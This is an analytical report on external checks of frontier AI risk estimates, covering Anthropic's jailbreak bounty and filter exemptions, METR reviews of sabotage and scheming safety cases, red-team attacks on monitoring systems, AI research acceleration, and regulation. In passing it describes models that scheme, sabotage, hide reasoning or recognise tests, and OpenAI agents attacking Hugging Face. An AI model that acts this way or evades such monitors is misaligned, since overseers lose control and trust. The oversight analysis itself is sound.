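Repeating the published trial would still not show how much Opus 4.6 helps, because Anthropic ran the trial on Opus 4. Anthropic saves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for weaker safeguards. Every participant with Opus 4 made at least one critical mistake, but that is weak evidence about people using a newer model. The February verdict therefore relies heavily on the next two links.

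### The safeguards

Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month take part. They test the filters with eight harmful questions about biology. As of February, the company knew of no universal jailbreak made public since the programme began in May 2025. Participants and other testers had found some privately, and these took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped.

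A checker who re-runs the old attacks learns whether the fixes still work. Finding new weaknesses requires new attackers, preferably with their own questions, and the result depends on their skill. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources. A hundred failed attacks by amateurs may be weaker evidence that the safeguards hold than one failed attempt by that institute. The results also go out of date, because Anthropic often changes its filters.

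Readers can check some of the argument with simple arithmetic. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker who needed 30 days of help could get it over 150 to 300 days by working only when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic expects the whole project to take months anyway, so this would delay the attacker but not stop them. The company's better argument is that most jailbreaks also seem to make the model's answers worse, which outsiders could test directly.

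### Exposure

In February Anthropic said the people who could use its models without the filters included up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, users with security clearances on a version for US government networks, and a few hundred others. An auditor could have recounted these exemptions and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's February risk report left out the contractors who rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that about 50,000 people had access to models without the biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026, and that they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the recording of flagged messages. Anthropic wrote in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk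 surface", and it raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

An outsider could have found this gap without knowing any biology by listing every route to the models and sending the same test prompts through each. Anthropic already ran such tests on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but they didn't expose the problem. A checker who had accepted the company's list of routes would have missed it too.

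Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An outsider who repeated the search with Sonnet 5 would probably miss whatever it had missed. Reading a random sample could also miss many dangerous exchanges. If someone read 3,000 exchanges and found no dangerous ones, the 95 percent upper limit on their rate would be about 1 in 1,000, which still allows 133,000 of them. Planting some known dangerous conversations and counting how many the search finds would be more useful.

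### From the links to a verdict

Recalculating the final judgement requires numbers for the steps that lead to it. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Anthropic cites, derives them from past attacks and expert estimates. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of people with a science degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a figure another team can dispute without rejecting the rest of the model.

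*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more elaborate method to estimate the risk from cyber attacks. It starts with the risk from each type of attack without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. People and language models then estimate how much an AI system with given scores on hacking tests would change each factor in that risk. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, combines the estimates, and random sampling from the network produces a range for the total harm.

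Re-running such a model can reveal a programming mistake, but the estimates are mostly judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that data on cyber attacks are scarce and soon out of date, and that an attack on one system can spread to others. Suppose the harm is the product of four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or nine, but if all four lean the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. A second group of experts can reveal some of that uncertainty, provided they didn't take their estimates from the first. Later attack figures could test a cyber model, but biological attacks are so rare that such a test is hardly possible for them.

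How a developer combines experts' answers also matters. In a trial concerning new biological weapons, Anthropic reported that no example had worried all the experts, though some had worried some of them. If an alarm required every expert to be worried, adding experts would make it less likely. For example, if each expert independently had a 70 percent chance of being worried by a dangerous example, three experts would all be worried 34 percent of the time, and ten only 3 percent.

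### The objection that nobody can calculate these risks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, or on a well-tested theory of how they happen. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so they regard the published figures as personal judgements that only look like measurements. Asking more people for such figures wouldn't make the estimates more reliable.

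Their objection was to estimates of extinction risk, and it applies to only some parts of an estimate for the narrower risk of a biological attack. Outsiders can count how often a model completes a task or a filter fails, but nobody can count how many people would attempt mass murder if they had better help. An estimate that multiplies the measured rates by a guess at that number is still a guess, even if many people reproduce the calculation.

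In its August estimate for new biological weapons, as Mowshowitz reports it, Anthropic put the chance that a given group tries to make one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would follow if there were ten such groups. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If ten teams each produced an estimate this uncertain, and an analyst averaged them on a logarithmic scale and treated their errors as independent, the range would shrink to a factor of about seven. That would be the false precision that critics of such estimates fear, because the teams would still know no more about terrorists than before.

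Comparing the estimates avoids the danger that comes from averaging them. The two teams' estimates of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, and a reader who had seen only one would not have known how uncertain it was. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers even when these are guesses, partly so that critics can explain why the numbers are wrong.

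The comparison also shows where more research would help. The high end of Anthropic's range would still be 100 times the low end if the chance of use were settled, and 40 times if the chance of an attempt were settled. Mowshowitz thinks the figure for an attempt looks low, at least for large nations, and the figure for use is far too low, especially for accidental release, which has happened before. Historians and biologists could investigate these objections, which would have been hard to make if Anthropic had published only the word "low".

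## What outsiders found when they rechecked frontier-model risk estimates

Outsiders have published only a few checks of frontier-model risk estimates, and METR did most of them. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, shows six reviews of developers' risk reports or testing methods between October 2025 and November 2026, five of them about Anthropic. The checkers' ability to redo the work depended mostly on what the developer let them see, which ranged from a public paper to eleven weeks of access to internal data.

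### A safety case reviewed from the outside

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer never intended). Six people reviewed it, each working about a day a week for three months, and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise they relied on public documents.

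DeepMind's argument has two premises:

- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- In tests, Gemini lacked at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the test results support only the second, so re-running the tests would provide no evidence about the first.

The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established the first premise, which it had supported by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. However, two faulty software releases caused large losses even though nobody involved was being stealthy. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more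 than $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers had set for "severe harm" because DeepMind hadn't defined the term. Both events were also accidents, so they are weak evidence about how often ordinary oversight would miss deliberate sabotage. They show that the premise needs more support, but not that Gemini was dangerous.

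Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" in the safety case meant a few DeepMind teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear to them whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release. DeepMind didn't say what evidence would make the argument out of date, even though the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities and developers are always trying to improve some of them.

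The reviewers lost time because they had so little access; DeepMind could probably have settled some of these questions in an email. The reviewers drew up their own list of ways an internal model could cause harm, which is close to an independent recalculation but produced no numbers. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do.

### The missing threshold for gpt-oss

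Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI trained a deliberately dangerous test version of gpt-oss on hacking puzzles and on biology tasks with web browsing. They concluded that even this version was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold.

METR (2025) reviewed the method. It received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR made 17. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

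Some of METR's most urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. The earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as "High". An early version of the test had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI fixed it, re-ran all the models, and added similar tasks to the training data.

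METR also asked what results would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI first said that it decides "holistically", then that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Without those thresholds, an outsider could repeat every test and still not know whether the results put the model in the "High" category.

The timing was better than in most of the other cases. OpenAI received the comments before releasing the model, while it could still change the experiments.

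### Two estimates of sabotage risk

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. The team considered nine routes to harm and gave three general reasons for the low estimate: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

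For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the full report, a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of the test data, and questioned staff in writing and in interviews. METR classed an issue as "significant" if it added real uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three and nine. The drop probably understates how much Anthropic improved the report, because some of the remaining issues were new and the company had also fixed problems that METR raised only in conversation.

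METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that evidence about complex tasks doesn't carry over to simple ones. A model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning that the tests would reveal. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited. Anthropic had also cited how easily outsiders can trick Opus 4 into misbehaving. METR rejected this as evidence because it reveals very little about whether a model can carry out a complicated plan.

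Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This time METR was most worried that the model might recognise the company's tests of its behaviour. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so they could have missed more. Besides the material Anthropic supplied, METR (2026) used new data on the model's abilities, from its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it hadn't released.

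METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic could get it only by releasing the model, so it wouldn't have been available to someone using the same argument to decide on the release.

Estimates of sabotage risk also depend on software that monitors what AI agents do inside the company. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October METR reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR said both tests found new vulnerabilities. Neither tested a whole risk estimate, but both provided new evidence about a safeguard that a reviewer would otherwise have to take on trust.

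### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research and development. If AI could do most of the research, progress might become too fast for people to control. Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field.

The public couldn't check most of the evidence. METR lists Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the model. METR had seen some of this material through earlier work with the company.

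METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse, and framed the questions badly. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

A made-up survey shows how much these faults can matter. Suppose a company asks 20 employees, chosen at random, whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. The 95 percent upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes is about 14 percent. If instead only 19 answered no, and the one who didn't answer would have said yes, the limit is about 22 percent. If the lowest answer offered is "unlikely", an employee who puts the chance at 1 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent may tick the same box.

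A larger sample would help only with the first problem. The employees use the same tools and hear the same opinions at work, so they can all make the same mistake. The question is also factual, so one employee who has watched the model do the job provides better evidence than many who haven't.

More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers, and the speedup could be dangerous too. Asking more people the same question wouldn't have revealed this omission.

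METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. So the conclusion was probably right, but the published argument for it was inadequate. Anthropic drafted changes in response, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the revised text.

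### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

By August 2026 the question was how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's safety policy has a threshold for this, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises in two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of its investigation.)

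Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5 percent gap between 1.97 and two is well within the uncertainty of any such estimate.

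METR then made its own estimate, after Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, with around 15 interviews. METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so its estimate was mainly a recalculation from Anthropic's data, and any error in the company's test scores would affect both results.

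The main public estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR calculated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. The interval therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method.

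The estimated acceleration depends heavily on when the faster period begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter article, makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's models. If the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3. The later start leaves only two months of data, so a single impressive model, Claude Mythos Preview, determines the result.

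Another choice is whether to treat Mythos Preview as a one-off jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's public graph with a jump at that model and a steeper line afterwards, which gave a factor of 1.63. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later gave 1.69. Counting a one-off jump as part of the trend overstates the new growth rate. Suppose an index that used to grow by 15 points a year gains 5 points at once and another 24 over the following year. The total gain of 29 is 1.9 times the old annual growth, but the underlying rate has risen only 1.6 times, and that is the better guide to the next year. dprkay still suspected that METR was right about the current pace and that the doubling was just more recent.

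The cause is harder to establish than the rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. That might also help explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since the earlier period would already include their faster progress.

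People also used "twice as fast" for different quantities. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic's August comparison was between research with AI and research without it, while METR's index compares the present with the past. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI hadn't doubled its pace, even though the pace had doubled mostly because of AI.

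In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated a different quantity, the speed of individual researchers. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa had.

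In Cotra's simple model, with her figures, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Better methods depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so doubling labour makes their discovery about 1.4 times (√2) as fast. Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth hasn't changed. Working backwards from a doubling of progress, Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must now be making researchers roughly ten times as productive.

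Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the most important part of METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. But dprkay could test the choice of trend line only because the graph was public.

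METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so its result doesn't seem to come from its own expectations. But METR had read Anthropic's private estimate of just under two, so its work wasn't blind.

The verdicts still differed. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought the company had already met it.

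### The mistakes outsiders found

Ord and colleagues divide failures into those of theory, model and calculation, and this division also works for these estimates. The theory might be an account of what an AI would need to cause harm, and "model" here means the analyst's choice of what to include and measure.

| Estimate | Kind of check | Theory | Model | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scheming | Review | Severe harm may not require great stealth | Harm and scope undefined; no expiry | – |
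| gpt-oss, misuse | Review | – | No published criteria for "High" | Early test overstated scores |
| Claude Opus 4, sabotage | Review | Bad goals may not show in reasoning | Task complexity unclear; some irrelevant evidence | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | Review, with some new data | – | Model may recognise tests | – |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | Review | – | Weak survey; partial automation left out | Missing answer counted as "no" |
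| Anthropic's pace of progress | Recalculation | Cause of the speed-up disputed | Closeness to the threshold left out; result depends on trend line | – |

Some of these labels are debatable. The overstated ProtocolQA scores would be a model error if the problem was in the questions rather than the scoring. The trend-line problem and the dispute over the cause apply to METR's estimate at least as much as to Anthropic's.

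Most of the problems are in the model column, but calculation mistakes may not be rare. Nearly all these checks were reviews, and a reviewer can spot a badly designed survey much more easily than a bug in the scoring software. METR presumably noticed the miscounted answer because it had seen more than Anthropic's summary. Finding out how common such mistakes are would take more recalculations.

The reviews are equally weak evidence of how often developers reach the wrong verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both sabotage reviews and both reviews of automated research. Even if those four had been a random sample, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of verdicts METR would reject would be about 53 percent. They weren't random, since one evaluator reviewed one company with that company's cooperation.

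The cases show that outsiders can find serious gaps in an argument after a developer's own experts have examined it. Anthropic's internal critics had also reviewed the first sabotage report, and METR's earlier draft still listed six significant issues. The cases can't show which developer is most careful, because Anthropic fills most of the table largely as a result of publishing its estimates and letting METR examine them, and a developer that publishes no risk estimate doesn't appear in it.

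## What laws and company commitments now require

Anthropic voluntarily let METR examine its risk estimates. The main rules for frontier models in Europe and the United States require developers to assess severe risks and disclose something about the results, but none requires anyone outside the company to redo the estimates.

### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, and a code of practice describes how. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that deals with severe harm, asks signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

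Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the independent assessment if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

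The first exception has the same weakness as the safety levels for electronic systems, because a mistake in the developer's own analysis can also exclude the outside evaluator who might have found it. The second exception depends on how many evaluators there are, and few exist now.

Even when neither exception applies, the outside evaluators assess the model, which is only part of a risk estimate. They may gather new data on what it can do and how well its safeguards work, but they don't have to build their own account of how an attack would unfold or check who can use the model without its filters. An evaluator could test Claude's knowledge of virology perfectly without learning about the 50,000 people that Anthropic's February report left out.

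The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can enforce these parts of the Act from August 2026.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when a company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. Like the NRC, the Commission may redo the company's work but doesn't have to.

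### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties. With each new frontier model they must summarise their assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any.

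SB 53 could indirectly make replication compulsory. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so if a company's framework promised an independent recalculation, the state could enforce that promise.

Companies have little reason to make definite promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, mentions "resource-intensive third party evaluations" as one form of additional evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but says the decision "reflects a holistic judgment". OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, with advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate". Recording those conditions is useful, and DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't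 include them. But it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken a promise to consult experts when appropriate.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator but does not require risk estimates to be redone.

California came close to requiring more. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year, and a draft of SB 53 would have done the same from 2030. Those audits would have tested whether a developer complied with the rules and its own procedures, so a developer could have passed by faithfully applying a faulty method.

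### Pledges to the White House

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge leaves each company to decide how thorough the check is, which could range from reading a summary to repeating every test.

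The federal government also tests models itself under agreements with companies. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or no safeguards. This lets the government collect its own data on dangerous abilities, but companies that haven't signed don't have to take part.

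A broader federal framework for vetting models before release is also optional. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only the companies that might take part would know the details. If the framework does call for recalculation, the public can't tell whether anyone has done it. A more open proposal in Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a part on independent verification, but it is a discussion draft from June, not law.

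### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers to examine an unredacted or lightly redacted risk report in certain circumstances. Anthropic said at the time that its models didn't yet require outside review, so METR's first reviews were voluntary pilots. In the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to criticise its reasoning but doesn't ask them for a second estimate of the risk.

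The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The company's own governance bodies review the safety case.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone beyond their written policies by bringing evaluators into their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving outsiders ongoing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged the same. Anthropic began with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls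 into them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower, and the terms vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
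| Access | Similar to in-house risk assessors | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Timing | Ongoing | Not tied to a release | Training, testing and internal use | From December 2026, not tied to a release |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One public report, on released models only |
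| Redaction or veto | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information | The same, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; a board committee gets the full text |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the arrangement is closer to supplementation than to a check.

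The other assignments leave room for real replication. Apollo gets the tools and computing power to run its own tests of four claims, including the claim that training didn't reward models for subverting controls. METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run it is examining. Transluce can use some of its own tests. But the evaluators have only the access OpenAI grants, and they aren't required to produce a risk estimate to compare with the company's.

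None of OpenAI's assignments has to finish before a particular model goes on sale. That is sensible for dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside its developer long before its release. But the danger of misuse by customers begins at release, and a report that arrives afterwards can't inform the decision to release the model.

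OpenAI's safety cases could eventually give outsiders a definite set of claims to recheck. OpenAI says the embedded assessments complement its safety cases, some of which Transluce will see. For now, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study that is mostly a review of method, examining whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### What makes an evaluator independent

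An evaluator is independent if it can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it without losing anything it needs. That depends on who pays it, whether it or its staff own shares in the developer, how close its staff are to the developer's staff, and who controls what it publishes. Some critics would add the power to stop a release. A developer can ignore an evaluator that has every other kind of independence but lacks this power.

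Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In September 2026, a month before Anthropic set out its terms for METR, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails this kind of test. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority over the company.

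METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of the models, which Gyges points out are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone meant the money to reach METR.

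The funding is probably the weakest part of this case. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If that includes the RAND grant, the grant is about a seventh of the total. The free use of models matters more, because METR can find other donors but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. A developer can therefore have leverage over an evaluator without paying it.

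METR acknowledged this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of several developers. It said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its process and which redactions it contested. This admission is better evidence than any chain of grants, because it describes an effect on the work. The effect has limits, though, since METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that Anthropic's models may already have crossed a warning threshold.

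Staff ties are harder to weigh. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would often have to step aside, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would cost little compared with METR's budget. Excluding everyone with such ties would be much harder, since few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, but these deal with jobs and money more easily than with friendships.

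Gyges's complaint about staff numbers is hard to dispute, since METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. A small team can still redo one important calculation, as the NRC's staff do when they check a sample of a company's cases. But it can't watch everything the company does, and Amodei proposed something closer to that when he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

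OpenAI's programme drew different objections, mostly about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

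The limits on conversations may do more harm than the limits on data, since individuals raised the alarm at Maine Yankee and Diablo Canyon. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the monitoring software misses one internal system. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what information was missing.

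OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both replies are compatible with the criticism, because assessors can have deep access to a few things without being able to find out what else they should have asked for. Transluce can at least publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

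### Publishing a verdict without the evidence

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept a right to redact, which affects whether anyone can check them. The terms of the November assessment of Anthropic's pace let the company remove any non-public information, and much of the evidence is missing as a result. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much METR relied on evidence withheld from them.

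OpenAI's terms for Transluce have a similar effect. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, which is above the managers whose work Transluce is checking but still within OpenAI.

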